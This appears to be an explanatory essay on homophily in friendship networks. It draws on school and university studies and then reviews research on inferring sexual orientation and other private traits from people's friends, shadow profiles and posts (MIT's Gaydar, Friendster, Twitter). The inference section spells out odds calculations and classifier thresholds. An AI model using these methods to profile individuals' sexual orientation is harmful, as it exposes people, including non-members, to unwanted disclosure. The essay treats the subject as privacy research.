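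They also warn that friending bias doesn't necessarily reflect a preference, and their comparison of settings supports this. Low-SES people had an average bias of 0.17 in their neighbourhoods but −0.03 in their religious groups. The same people showed much more bias in every other setting, so the difference isn't due to religious groups attracting unusually open people. Something about the setting itself must affect who becomes friends.

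Bias was higher on average in high schools that were larger, more racially diverse, or had more pupils in advanced and gifted classes. The pattern for advanced classes fits poorly with Rosche's finding that separate courses contribute relatively little. But it is only a correlation, and schools with more pupils in these classes may differ in other ways that also affect friendships.

### Sex

Boys and girls grow up in the same households, so differences in opportunity can explain little of the separation between them. *Contact, conflict, or opportunity?* (Cartier van Dissel, Lintner and colleagues, 2026) compares pupils' preferences for friends of their own sex, ethnicity and class on a single scale, using the friendships of nearly 5,000 pupils in 228 Czech classrooms. The scale is the probability that a pupil would choose the classmate from their own group if offered one from each group,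 so 0.5 means no preference. The analysis accounts for the fact that each choice leaves fewer classmates to choose from.

In evenly divided classes, the probability for sex was 0.82 for girls and 0.83 for boys. For socioeconomic status (SES), it was only 0.51 for low-SES pupils and 0.52 for high-SES pupils. For ethnicity, it was 0.71 for non-Czech pupils and 0.60 for Czech pupils, although the Czech figure was too uncertain to distinguish from 0.5. A pupil's friends are therefore strong evidence of the pupil's sex. Among adults' confidants, counting relatives together with friends hides much of the sorting by sex.

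Preferences for friends of the same sex also seem hard to change. Vit and Raabe (2026), in *Rigid boundaries, selective salience*, followed friendships over time in 708 classrooms from a survey of adolescents in four European countries. Pupils' preference for their own sex was largely the same whatever the balance of boys and girls in the class, though there was modest evidence that it was stronger where girls were the minority, mainly among the girls.

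Cartier van Dissel and colleagues found a much larger effect, and for both sexes. Their estimates imply that a girl is about 2.6 times as likely to choose a given girl as a given boy when boys are 30% of her classmates, and about eight times as likely when boys are 70%. They interpret this as support for conflict theory, which predicts that people favour their own group more when another group is larger and seems more threatening.

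The same pattern could arise even if no pupil's preferences changed. Suppose half the pupils befriend only their own sex and the other half have no preference. When their own sex makes up 70% of their classmates, 85% of pupils' friends are of the same sex, and the average pupil appears to favour a same-sex classmate by a factor of about 2.4. When their own sex makes up 30%, only 65% of friends are of the same sex, but the apparent factor rises to 4.3, because having only same-sex friends is much further from what chance would produce. The Czech model allows preferences to vary between pupils, which should remove some of this effect, but it assumes that they follow a bell curve, and many of the pupils named only friends of their own sex. Rigid preferences of the kind Vit and Raabe describe could therefore account for part of the Czech result.

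Neither study supports the hope that having more classmates of the other sex weakens the preference for one's own.

### When friends affect a pupil's racial identity

The research described so far treats each pupil's race as fixed, and so unaffected by friendships, though able to affect them. Schaefer, Villalta and colleagues (2024), in *Some Birds Have Mixed Feathers*, tested this assumption. They surveyed 3,036 pupils at two American high schools, one in the Midwest and one in the Southwest, up to three times between spring 2017 and spring 2018. About 25% of the Midwestern pupils and 40% of the Southwestern pupils reported more than one racial or ethnic group. These pupils also said which group they felt most a part of, and 38% in the Midwest and 23% in the Southwest changed their answer at least once.

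Friends might lead a mixed-race pupil to adopt a new racial identity or to keep an existing one. To distinguish these effects, Schaefer and colleagues used a model that simulates friendships and identities changing in small steps. Pupils in the model could switch only between groups in their own reported background. Each additional friend who shared a pupil's identity multiplied the odds of keeping it by 1.7 in the Midwestern school and by 1.2 in the Southwestern school, though the Southwestern result fell just short of statistical significance.

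Schaefer and colleagues found no significant evidence that friends led pupils to adopt a new identity. This is not strong evidence against such an effect, because the study covered only a year, and the Midwestern estimate for adopting an identity was positive but imprecise, at half the size of the estimate for keeping one. The result also depends on letting pupils adopt only identities from their own background. When the researchers let every pupil adopt any race, including pupils who had reported only one, the results wrongly indicated that friends were changing one another's identities.

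This influence explained only 1% to 3% of racial homophily over six months, compared with 22% to 33% for pupils' direct selection of friends by race. Nearly half carried over from the friendships and identities that existed at the start. In a simulation of four years, the share due to influence rose to 5% in one school and 11% in the other. Schaefer and colleagues conclude that assuming friends have no effect on racial identity may do little harm in a model of friendship, as long as the model lets identities change. That assumption is reasonable for a school as a whole, where most pupils report a single race and have no other identity to adopt.

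Friendships are a less safe guide when a model predicts an individual's race. Mixed-race pupils may have kept a stated identity partly because their friends share it, so friends may predict a pupil's recorded race better than they predict the pupil's ancestry. A single label also hides some similarities. Two mixed-race pupils were 1.1 to 1.3 times as likely to become friends if they had any racial group in common, even after adjustment for their main identities. A dataset with one race per person would count some of these friendships as interracial.

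### What integrating a school changes

Bringing pupils from different backgrounds into the same school leads to friendships between them. Chetty and colleagues compared year groups within the same high school that happened to differ in their share of pupils from the richest fifth of families. When that share rose by 10 percentage points, the share of these richer pupils among the friends of pupils from the poorest fifth rose by 8.9 points on average. The effect was smaller in schools with more friending bias. The researchers found similar results when they compared pupils born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who were therefore in different year groups.

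These changes were small and accidental, and a large reform might alter the bias itself. Friending bias was highest in schools with about equal numbers of pupils from families above and below the median. Chetty and colleagues suggest that members of a small group have less chance to form their own clique. The peak that Moody found at a moderate level of racial mixing may have a similar cause, since in the most mixed schools no single group has to be very large.

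Integration does not seem to weaken pupils' preference for friends of their own ethnicity or class. In the Czech classrooms, this preference was no weaker where the other group was larger, so any extra friendships across groups came from greater opportunity. The evidence for ethnicity is weak, however, because few classes had many non-Czech pupils.

Interracial friendships can also be common where romantic relationships are mostly within race. In *Do interracial friendships increase the odds of having an interracial romantic relationship* (2026), 80% of pupils at diverse American middle schools had at least one friend of another race in eighth grade. By twelfth grade, a third of those in a relationship had a partner of another race. Pupils who had had an interracial friend were more likely to have an interracial relationship, though a general openness to other races could explain both.

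Where a school is already diverse, changing its intake may achieve less than changing what happens inside it. Evanston Township High School and Walter Payton College Preparatory High School, two Chicago-area schools, have similar shares of pupils from families of above-median socioeconomic status (SES), but Evanston has much more friending bias. Payton admits pupils by examination, so they are more alike academically, while Evanston takes everyone in its area and has more separation between its classes. Chetty and colleagues estimate that removing the bias at Evanston would raise the high-SES share of its low-SES pupils' friends by about 7.5 percentage points.

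Integration also has to be judged across schools, because a high-SES pupil who joins one school leaves another. If every pupil has the same number of friends and there is no friending bias, the number of friendships across class lines in a school of a given size is proportional to the low-SES share of its pupils multiplied by the high-SES share, which is greatest when each share is one half. Almost 80% of the pupils at Phillips Exeter Academy, an elite private school, come from families above the median. Its low-SES pupils have many high-SES friends, but under these assumptions an evenly divided school of the same size would have about 1.6 times as many friendships across class lines.

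Schools can also reduce segregation by how they assign pupils to classes. *Friendship segregation and class composition in schools* (2025) finds that friendships are more segregated in classes where traits overlap, especially where sex overlaps with another trait. If most of the boys in a class belong to one ethnic group and most of the girls to another, pupils who choose friends only by sex will also end up divided by ethnicity. A school can avoid this by balancing ethnic groups among both the boys and the girls in each class, without changing its intake or anyone's preferences.

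## What brings similar people together: a college class on Facebook and a university's email

Once people share a class, several processes influence which of them become friends, and most of these processes produce more ties between similar people than chance would. Researchers have tried to separate them in two ways. In *Beyond and Below Racial Homophily* (2010), Andreas Wimmer and Kevin Lewis fitted a statistical model to a single snapshot of a college class on Facebook. In *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network* (2009), Kossinets and Watts followed a university's email for an academic year and recorded which ties formed and which ended.

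### The causes of homophily

The simplest reason people form ties with similar people is that those are the people available to them, which produces baseline homophily. McPherson and colleagues cite research finding that almost one in four American workplaces employed nobody from a racial minority.

Within the available pool, people mostly meet through shared places and activities. Even the layout of streets, dormitory corridors and seats in a legislature affects who gets to know whom. McPherson and colleagues describe a study of clubs and associations in which membership of a group connected a man, on average, to 37 other members, eight of them women, and a woman to 29, four of them men. Thomas (2019), in *Sources of Friendship and Structurally-Induced Homophily Across the Life Course*, used the first national survey to ask Americans how they had met their friends. Racial homophily generally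 declined as people aged, and changes in where they met friends largely explained the decline. Those changes did not explain how homophily by education varied with age, which was highest in friendships made in midlife.

Psychological experiments show that people are drawn to those they see as similar, so same-group preference is one explanation for why friends tend to be alike. This preference is hard to separate from ease of communication, because two people who know the same songs and jokes may find conversation easy and become friends without either wanting a similar friend.

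Reciprocity is the tendency to return a friendly gesture, and triadic closure is the tendency of friends of friends to become friends. Both can affect segregation even if nobody notices race or sex, because they build on ties that are already sorted.

Overlap between attributes, such as race and income, also adds to homophily. Peter Blau and his colleagues expected intermarriage between black and white Americans to depend on the relative size of the two groups in an area, as it did for other groups. They found this pattern only after allowing for the two groups' differences in education and income, which were larger in areas where black people made up more of the population.

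Finally, ties between dissimilar people may end sooner. McPherson and colleagues report that schoolchildren are more likely to drop friends of another race or sex, especially when the friendship is part of an incomplete triangle. Among investment bankers, working ties between people of similar age lasted longer, but ties between people of the same sex did not.

Differences in how fast ties end would have to be very large to produce strong homophily by themselves. If new ties form at random, the number of existing ties of each kind is proportional to the rate at which they form divided by the rate at which they end. In the example network, a minority member would have 60% of their ties inside the group only if ties to the majority ended six times as fast as ties within the minority. In the university's email, the odds that a tie would end were only about 1.2 times as high for the least similar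 pairs as for the most similar, so most of the sorting there happened when ties formed.

### How a model separates the causes

Wimmer and Lewis studied 736 students from a class of 1,640 at an elite American college. They took ties from photographs on Facebook, with each tie running from the student who posted a photograph to a classmate identified in it. They then used an exponential random graph model, which treats the observed network as one of the many networks that the same people could have formed. The model gives a network G the probability

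P(G) = exp(θ₁s₁(G) + θ₂s₂(G) + …) / Z.

Each s counts a feature of the network, such as ties between students of the same race, ties between roommates, returned ties or closed triangles. Each θ is the weight on a feature, and a positive weight makes networks with more of that feature more likely. Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The model is fitted by searching for the weights at which simulated networks match the real network's count of each feature on average.

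The weights also describe the odds of a tie between two students. If the students are of the same race, the odds are exp(θ) times what they would otherwise be, where θ is the weight on same-race ties. If the tie would also close a triangle, the odds are multiplied by a second factor.

An invented example shows why the model should include both shared race and common friends. Suppose two students of different races with no common friend have a 1% chance of a tie. Being of the same race doubles the chance, and having a common friend triples it. If 40% of same-race pairs and 10% of mixed pairs have a common friend, the average chance of a tie is 3.6% for same-race pairs and 1.2% for mixed pairs. Comparing these averages would suggest that sharing a race triples the chance. The model compares pairs that are alike in whether they have a common friend, and finds the true factor of two.

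### What Wimmer and Lewis found

Being roommates had a larger effect on whether two students had a tie than being of the same race. Reciprocity, closure and some other similarities, such as an elite background or coming from certain states, also had larger effects than race.

These comparisons rank factors by their effect on the chance of a tie between two students. A factor with a large effect on each pair can still account for few ties if it applies to few pairs. Suppose a student has three roommates and a 50% chance of a tie to each, which gives 1.5 ties on average. If the student also has 300 classmates of their own race, and sharing a race raises the chance of a tie from 1% to 2%, that adds three ties on average. Race would then account for more of the student's ties than sharing a room, though its effect on each pair is much smaller. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to how segregated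 the class would be if students stopped caring about race.

Much of Asian students' apparent preference for other Asian students was a preference for their own, narrower ethnic group. Suppose two Asian ethnic groups each make up 10% of a class, and their members favour their own group by a factor of four but are indifferent among all other students. About 31% of their friends will come from their own group and about 8% from the other Asian group. Asian students therefore make up 38% of their friends but only 20% of the class, and an analyst who had only the broad label would report a preference for Asian students as such, which nobody in the example has. A program trained on those labels could still predict the label "Asian" from a student's friends, but it would be relying on ties within the smaller ethnic groups.

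Wimmer and Lewis also found that reciprocity and closure amplified the effect of racial preference. Reciprocity can do this because a mutual tie requires two choices. If each student is twice as likely to choose a classmate of their own race as one of another race, and the two choices are independent, a same-race pair is four times as likely to form a mutual tie as a mixed pair. A general tendency to reciprocate makes mutual ties more common, which raises the same-race share of all ties.

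This argument holds only if students still favour their own race when deciding whose gesture to return. If they returned the same share of gestures from everyone, the returned ties would be as mixed as the original ones. A basic exponential random graph model builds the same preference into closure, because it multiplies the odds of a tie by the same factor for race whether or not two students have a common friend. Part of the amplification may therefore come from the form of the model rather than the students' behaviour.

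Photographs are also an imperfect record of friendship. If one student posts a group picture from a party and another student in it posts a second one from the same evening, the pictures create a returned tie and several closed triangles at once, even though nobody has answered an earlier gesture or met anyone through a friend. The estimated effects of reciprocity and closure could therefore be too large. The analysis also leaves out 904 students. If two students met through one of them, the common friend is missing from the data, and the model may attribute the tie to their shared race or some other similarity.

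The results also come from one elite college, where every student got in through the same selection process. Shared rooms may matter less at colleges where students commute from home. The model takes the class as given, so the comparison leaves out any effect of admissions on the racial mix.

### A friend of a friend

The example network shows what closure has to work with. A minority member has 60% of their ties in the minority and 40% in the majority. Their minority friends also have 60% of their ties in the minority, while their majority friends have 10%. A friend of a friend is therefore in the minority with probability

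0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40.

For a minority member, the probability that a friend of a friend is also in the minority is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40, between the 0.20 expected by chance and the 0.60 among direct friends. For a majority member, the probability that a friend of a friend is also in the majority is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85, between 0.80 by chance and 0.90 among direct friends. For both groups, the Coleman index falls from 0.5 among direct friends to 0.25 among friends of friends, and halves again with each further step.

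The calculation assumes that a friend's other friends follow the average for that friend's group. If everyone had exactly the average number of ties of each kind, a majority member's only minority friend would be the person we started from, and the figure of 0.40 would fall to about 0.33. The calculation also assumes that everyone in a group mixes in the same proportions, but in reality people in the same group differ in how they mix.

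Across the whole example network, 76% of friends of friends belong to the same group, compared with 84% of existing friends and 68% of people who would meet by chance. If people became friends with friends of friends at random, closure would therefore slightly reduce segregation, but the new ties would be less mixed than ties formed by chance meetings. In *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation*, Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues (2022) proved that both results hold in large networks where ties form independently and are more likely within groups than between them.

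Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues (2018), in *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks*, reached the more familiar conclusion that closure amplifies homophily. In their model, people replace old ties with new ones. They find some candidates through closure, among friends of friends, and the rest at random, and they accept candidates from their own group more readily. If there are two equal groups and people accept a same-group candidate twice as often as one from the other group, 67% of ties end up within groups when all candidates are random. This rises to 70% when half the candidates are friends of friends. The rise is larger when more of them are, and when all of them are, even a moderate preference can split the network into two separate parts.

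Abebe and colleagues objected that this model builds a preference for one's own group into closure itself. They changed one rule so that people favour their own group among random candidates but not among friends of friends. In the same example, the same-group share then settles at about 59%, below the 67% without closure. The dispute is therefore about whether people still favour their own group when a common friend has already brought them together. In this example, where people favour their own group by a factor of two among strangers, closure raises segregation only if the factor among friends of friends is more than 1.6.

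Asikainen and colleagues also fitted their model to real networks. In a large network of Facebook friends at one university, divided by year of graduation, allowing for closure reduced the preference needed to explain the observed homophily by up to about 60%. This upper limit assumes that all new ties come from closure. The model also does not include shared dormitories or courses, which bring students in the same year together regardless of their preferences.

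### A university's email over time

Kossinets and Watts could check whether two people had a common friend before they met or acquired one afterwards, which a single snapshot of a network cannot show. They had records, but not the contents, of about 7.2 million emails among 30,396 students, faculty and staff at a large American university. They counted a tie between two people if each had written to the other within the past 60 days, and they rebuilt the network for each of 210 days.

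The researchers scored every pair of people from 0 to 6 for similarity, with one point each for matching on sex, age, status (such as undergraduate or faculty), academic field, years at the university, and whether they came from the United States. They also recorded shared classes. To include people who took no classes, they treated two people as sharing a group if both had received at least 140 of the same group emails in a semester, which was true of only 1% of pairs.

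New ties formed mostly between people who were already close in the network. About 60% connected people with a common contact, and about 30% connected people who shared a group; some pairs had both. Two people with a common contact were about 30 times as likely to form a tie on a given day as two people one step further apart.

Similarity greatly raised the daily chance of a new tie across the university as a whole, but raised it much less among people who were already close. The table shows the size of these increases.

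| Pairs compared | Effect of each extra match | Six matches compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | × 1.89 | × 46 |
| Five or more steps apart | × 2.02 | × 68 |
| Four steps apart | × 1.64 | × 20 |
| Three steps apart | × 1.34 | × 5.9 |
| With a common contact | × 1.26 | × 4.1 |
| Sharing a group | × 1.03 | × 1.2 |

Among pairs of people who shared a group, similarity had almost no effect. Similarity varied more among these pairs than among other pairs, so the small effect was not due to everyone in a group being alike.

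People might still have chosen their groups and friends to meet others like themselves, so Kossinets and Watts looked at how pairs became close. The most similar pairs were about 14 times as likely as the least similar to acquire a common contact. Among pairs who were already three steps apart, they were about three times as likely, and among pairs who shared a group, similarity made no difference. Among pairs who shared no group in the autumn, the most similar were about 300 times as likely as the least similar to share one in the spring.

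Kossinets and Watts suggest that even a weak preference for similar people might produce strong homophily over many rounds of tie formation. Similar people join the same groups and meet the same people, most new ties then form within those groups and circles, and each new tie makes it easier to meet other similar people. This is speculation, since they did not simulate the process. They also list things that would slow it, including occasional ties between distant people and the need to email colleagues for work, whoever they are.

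The email data only partly support this account. The preference among people with a common contact, 1.26 for each match, is well below the 1.6 at which closure starts to raise segregation in the two-group example. By that rough standard, closure would make the network more mixed than if people met only strangers and each match doubled their chance of forming a tie. But the doubling among distant pairs may not reflect preference. Similar people who look distant in the email records may use the same library or belong to the same choir. If people's real preference is only 1.26 wherever they meet, closure would amplify it, as Kossinets and Watts suppose.

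The figure of 300 for joining a group is also less impressive than it looks, because some similar people share a "group" only in the sense that an administrator put them on the same list. Universities send many group emails to a single department or to students in a particular year, and field, status and years at the university are three of the six attributes in the similarity score.

The finding that similarity has almost no effect on ties within groups has a different weakness. Two people who differ in age, field and status but receive 140 of the same emails probably share something unrecorded, such as a sport or a research project. That shared interest would make a tie between them more likely, which could hide a preference for similar people. So the finding does not show that people in the same group are indifferent to similarity.

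The records didn't include race or economic status, for which preferences may be stronger. Because the study combined six attributes into one score, its results can't show whether, for example, sex still mattered within groups after age had stopped mattering. The study is good evidence that closeness in the network strongly limits whom people get to know, but it provides little evidence about how much of racial homophily this explains.

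### What such models can identify

Following a network over time does not remove the problem of unrecorded traits. If three members of a choir become friends one after another, the last friendship looks like closure, though the choir may have produced all three. *Homophily and transitivity in dynamic network formation* (2026) handles this by giving each pair its own fixed affinity, whatever the reason for it. Closure is then measured by how a pair's chance of having a tie changes when they gain or lose common friends. This works for constant traits, but not for a new interest that leads two people to the same friends and to each other.

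Researchers can also study changes that people did not choose. *Engineering Social Networks* (2026) studies two policies that changed how higher-education students were grouped, and separates the ties that shared membership creates directly from those that then arise through common friends. A college that allocates rooms at random offers a similar opportunity, because similarity cannot be the reason two students share a room. Researchers cannot assign race at random, so their estimates of racial preference will always depend on how well they have recorded the other differences between racial groups.

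The distinction matters when a college wants to change its students' friendships. If students befriend the friends of their friends, mixing the dormitories for a single year can have lasting effects, because the first mixed friendships lead to others. *Homophily and transitivity in dynamic network formation* warns that the effect will generally not last if the triangles of friends come from unrecorded similarities instead. Even when students do make friends through friends, the gain can fade. In a model of a growing network, Abebe and colleagues found that earlier interventions had larger immediate effects, but that their influence on the whole network shrank as later arrivals went back to the old pattern.

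What brings similar people together also matters for prediction when a model trained on one network is applied to another. Suppose two colleges have the same racial mix and students with the same preferences, but one assigns roommates at random and the other lets students choose. Friends' races would probably predict a student's race better at the second college, so a model trained there would be too confident at the first.

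## Inferring sexual orientation from friends: MIT's Facebook network and Friendster

A person's friends can indicate which group the person belongs to, even when most of those friends belong to another group. In the example network, 60% of a minority member's friends are in the minority, compared with 10% of a majority member's. Each minority friend therefore multiplies the odds that a person is in the minority by 0.6/0.1, or 6, and each majority friend multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. The odds start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, because the minority is a fifth of the population. For someone with m minority friends and n majority friends, they become

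odds = 0.25 × 6ᵐ × (4/9)ⁿ,

if each friend counts as a separate piece of evidence. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability.

| Friends whose group is known | Probability that the person is in the minority |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One majority | 10% |
| One minority | 60% |
| One of each | 40% |
| Two minority | 90% |
| Three minority, seven majority | 16% |
| Four minority, six majority | 71% |
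| Five of each | 97% |

Someone with four minority friends out of ten is probably a minority member, but a simple majority vote among the friends would classify that person as a majority member. The vote doesn't account for how unusual four minority friends would be for a majority member, who has one in ten on average.

Nearly all of the people the vote misclassifies are in the minority. Among people with ten friends, excluding five-five ties, it misclassifies about 17% of minority members and about 0.015% of majority members, although both groups have a Coleman index of 0.5. A minority member's expected share of same-group friends is 60%, so the actual share often falls below half by chance. This almost never happens to majority members, because their expected share is 90%. The odds formula classifies someone as minority if at least four of their ten friends are. It misclassifies 5.5% of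 minority members and 1.3% of majority members, and makes fewer mistakes overall.

The formula overstates the evidence when friends come in clusters. Suppose the ten friends are five couples, and the two people in each couple always belong to the same group. Each couple then counts as one piece of evidence, so two minority couples and three majority couples give a probability of 44% rather than 71%.

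### The MIT study

In 2007 Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to infer people's sexual orientation from their Facebook friends, as a project for a class on internet law and ethics (Marcus 2009, *‘Too much information’*). Their paper, *Gaydar*, which covered 4,080 profiles from the MIT network, appeared in the online journal First Monday (*Volume 14, Number 10*, 2009). According to its abstract, reprinted by FlowingData, the percentage of a user's friends who identified as gay men was strongly correlated with the user's own orientation.

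Jernigan and Mistree turned this percentage into a prediction with logistic regression, which sets the logarithm of the odds equal to a + bx, where x is the share of gay men among a person's friends, and fits a and b to data on people whose orientation is already known. The odds formula above has the same form when everyone has the same number of friends. But a regression on the share alone gives the same prediction for 4 gay men among 10 friends as for 40 among 100, whereas under the formula 40 among 100 would be almost conclusive. A person's friends are not independent pieces of evidence, so the regression is probably safer.

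On average, gay men had about seven times as many gay friends as straight men did. But the students had little data on gay men to learn from. The blog post *ネットの友だちを見れば誰がゲイか分かる* (roughly, "your online friends show who is gay", 2009) gives the counts as 1,544 straight men, 21 bisexual men and 33 gay men.

The students then applied the program to 947 people who had not stated their orientation. According to ABC News' *'Gaydar' on Facebook*, they couldn't verify all of the predictions and relied on what they knew about their classmates' lives offline. They knew of ten gay men in this group, and the program had identified all ten.

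This is a weak check. A program that finds only 74% of gay men has a 5% chance of finding all ten. The check also doesn't measure how many straight men the program mislabelled, so a program that labelled everybody gay would pass. The ten may also have been easy cases, since men whose classmates know they are gay probably have more openly gay friends than men who have told nobody.

The program did not accurately identify lesbians or bisexual people. This is unsurprising, since it was trained on only 21 bisexual men, and the share of a woman's friends who are gay men is not an obvious clue to whether she is a lesbian.

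### Rare groups and false positives

Gay men were about 2% of the men in the MIT data who had stated their orientation, compared with 20% in the example network. Suppose that 2% of men are gay, that every man has 100 friends, and that gay men make up 7% of a gay man's friends and 1% of a straight man's. A majority vote among friends would almost certainly class every man as straight. It would be right about 98% of men but identify none of the gay men, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance when one group is rare.

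The odds formula does much better. Each gay friend multiplies the odds that a man is gay by 7, and each other friend multiplies them by about 0.94. A man with five gay friends out of 100 has a 47% probability of being gay, and a man with six has an 87% probability. In a group of 1,000 men, 20 of them gay, a program that labels everyone with six or more gay friends as gay finds about 14 of the gay men and, on average, mislabels fewer than one straight man.

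That success depends on straight men all having similar circles of friends. Suppose instead that 3% of straight men have as many gay friends as gay men do, perhaps because they met most of their friends through a gay roommate. The program then mislabels about 21 straight men, and only 40% of the men it labels gay are gay, because straight men far outnumber gay men.

Such a program may also be more or less accurate for people who have not stated their orientation, because it was trained on people who had. Gay men who keep their orientation private may have fewer openly gay friends, in which case the program will miss more of them. But gay men may also be more common among people who don't state their orientation, in which case a larger share of the program's positive labels will be correct. Testing the program on people who state their orientation cannot show whether either is true.

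### A larger test on Friendster

*Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2014) used far more data, from Friendster, a social networking site that preceded Facebook. The Internet Archive had copied Friendster's public pages before the site closed its social features. The researchers used 3.4 million public profiles from the first 20 million accounts, with 11 million friendships among them. They worked out each user's orientation from their gender and their stated interest in dating, or having a relationship with, men, women or both.

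These labels are rough. About a quarter of the one million users who stated an interest count as bisexual, which suggests that some people chose both sexes for reasons other than their orientation.

In the first test, the researchers hid the orientation of a random subset of these users and tried to recover it with a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs included counts of the genders, relationship statuses and orientations of people up to three steps away, with extra weight for friends who had many friends in common with the user. The researchers varied the share of users whose orientation they gave the model.

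The results for lesbians, who were 2% of the users tested, show that a single figure can be misleading. Up to 60% of the users the model labelled as lesbians were lesbians (its precision), but the model found only 2% to 4% of the lesbians tested (its recall).

Gizmodo reported that the Friendster data could predict sexual orientation with 60% accuracy, against 5% for guessing. The 5% can't be a baseline for all users, because labelling every user a straight man would have been right 47% of the time. The 60% is therefore probably the precision for one small group, which would have badly misled readers who took it for the chance of being identified.

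Sarigol and colleagues also measured how much the predictions improved when more users disclosed their orientation. They scored the predictions with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as the assortativity coefficient. Their "privacy leak factor", the slope of kappa against the share of users who disclose, was 0.24 for gay men and 0.02 for straight men.

The factor of twelve measures how quickly prediction improves with disclosure, not how accurate it is, so it does not mean that gay men were twelve times as exposed. Gay men were hard to identify when only a tenth of users disclosed. But the privacy of a gay man who kept quiet on Friendster depended much more than a straight man's on how many other people also kept quiet.

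### People who had not joined

A site can also hold information about people who have no account, because members upload contact lists from their phones and email. Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* describes a 2013 Facebook bug that exposed the email addresses and phone numbers of about six million users. Afterwards, some users noticed that Facebook had filled in phone numbers they had never given it, taking them from their friends' contact lists. A hidden file of this kind is called a shadow profile.

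Friendster numbered its accounts in the order people joined, so Sarigol and colleagues could treat later users as people who had not joined yet. They trained a model on the earlier users and assumed that 50%, 70% or 90% of these had shared their contacts. The model then predicted the later users' gender and sexual orientation from those contacts and the contacts' own friends, without any information from the later users themselves.

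When 60% of users had joined and 90% of them shared their contacts, the model correctly classified 52% of the outsiders who had at least one friend on the site. If the outsiders had the same mix of orientations as the users in the first test, that is only slightly better than calling everyone a straight man. When about a tenth of a gay man's friends were gay men, the model identified him only 9% of the time. That figure rose when gay men made up more of his friends or more of his friends' friends. The next section examines inference from friends of friends.

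Prediction improved as the site grew, but more for some groups than others. With 90% of members sharing their contacts, the leak factor for growth was 0.30 for bisexual women, 0.21 for straight men, 0.10 for gay men and almost zero for lesbians. Gay men's predictability rose twelve times as fast as straight men's when more users disclosed, but only half as fast when more people joined. These data don't support a general rule that small groups lose more privacy than large ones.

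Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, used Friendster data to study sexual orientation and relationship status. He found that the size of the network and members' readiness to share contacts multiply each other's effect on predictions about outsiders. Suppose an outsider has ten friends. If 20% of them have joined, raising the share of members who upload their contacts from 50% to 90% makes 0.8 more of these friends visible on average. If 80% have joined, the same change makes 3.2 more visible. In the example network, just one visible minority friend raises the probability that an outsider is in the minority from 20% to 60%.

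These tests may overstate what the site could have known at the time. The archived pages show who was friends with whom when the Internet Archive copied them. Some friendships between earlier and later users may have begun only after the later user joined, so they could not have appeared in anyone's contact list before then. The studies show that a company could build such profiles, but they don't show that any company did.

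Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, studied a site that was still active. They predicted that a user lived in the most common city among friends who had joined earlier and had used Twitter's phone apps, which they took as a sign that those friends had shared their contacts. The prediction was correct for 32% of users, and its median error was 69 kilometres, compared with 6,309 kilometres for a guess based on randomly chosen users. The error was smaller for people with more of these contact-sharing friends.

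Random users are a weak baseline because they came from all over the world. Location is also easy to predict, since people mostly know others who live nearby. The Twitter study is good evidence that a site can learn about outsiders through its members, but it provides little evidence of how well it could infer their sexual orientation.

### From friends to posts

*What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, a systematic review, found only seven studies that tested whether sexual orientation could be inferred, and only two of those used network data as the predictor.

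Newer work mostly studies other traits or uses other kinds of data. *Taipan* (2026) presents a method for inferring several sensitive attributes at once from a network, using homophily and correlations between the attributes. If a company deletes one sensitive column before sharing its data, it may therefore still be possible to reconstruct that column from the other columns and the network ties.

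Language models can also infer traits from what people write. *GraphProfiler* (2026) presents a method that gathers clues from across a person's posts to infer attributes such as age, income and relationship status. Many of the clues were indirect traces of work, education or culture. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026), another benchmark of how much can be inferred from people's posts, includes sexual orientation among its 28 attributes.

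Such methods use the person's own words, which the Friendster model did not have. An observer can also combine those words with evidence from friends. In the example network, someone with one known minority friend and one known majority friend has a 40% probability of being in the minority. A clue in that person's posts that multiplies the odds by 6 would raise the probability to 80%, if the clue is independent of the friends.

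### Why one person's choice is not enough

Hiding one's friend list offers little protection by itself. As Zheleva and Getoor (2009) point out in *To Join or Not to Join*, someone who hides the list still appears on friends' public lists. If half of all users hide their lists, a person with ten friends still has five visible ties on average, and the chance that all ten friends hide theirs is about one in a thousand.

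Observers can also guess ties that nobody has made public. *Learning-based Privacy-Preserving Graph Publishing Against Sensitive Link Inference Attacks* (2025) describes how an attacker can infer hidden friendships from similarities in the public part of a network. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) found in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* that members' contact lists were enough to deduce a substantial share of the relationships between non-members. The company that runs a site can also still see any list that a member hides from other users.

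People who withhold their own label don't hide their friends' labels, and withholding can itself be a clue. If a fifth of people are in the minority, and half of them withhold their label but only a tenth of the majority do, someone who withholds it has a 56% probability of being in the minority before anyone looks at their friends.

A person could also weaken the evidence by adding friends from the other group. In the example network, a minority member with six minority friends out of ten would need eight more majority friends to bring the probability below one half. An observer could give less weight to added friends who had no friends in common with the person, as the Friendster model already did.

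Friends do not reveal every trait, though. Zheleva and Getoor studied 1,598 first-year students at a small college. A majority vote among a student's Facebook friends predicted gender correctly 50.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and political views 57.6% of the time, against 56.5% for always naming the most common view. About half of all friendships in that network joined students of the same gender, so the gender of a student's friends gave almost no information about the student's own.

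Users' groups revealed more about them than their friends did. On Flickr, a photo-sharing site, predictions based on the groups people had joined got their country right 63.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for always guessing the most common country. The method stopped working if users with private profiles stayed out of groups dominated by one country. Users can therefore get some protection by choosing groups carefully, but they have to know which groups are revealing, and the name of one that revealed a user's country, "::PONX::", gave no hint of this. Gundecha, Tang and colleagues note in *Exploring Personal Attributes from Unprotected Interactions* that people also interact through posts on public pages, which profile settings do not protect.

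Withholding information protects privacy more when many people do it at once. The Flickr predictions became less accurate as more profiles went private, and the Friendster model did worse when fewer users disclosed their orientation. But a person who discloses gets the benefit, such as finding a partner, while friends share the loss of privacy. In his interview with Science News, Garcia compared the problem to climate change, which nobody can solve alone.

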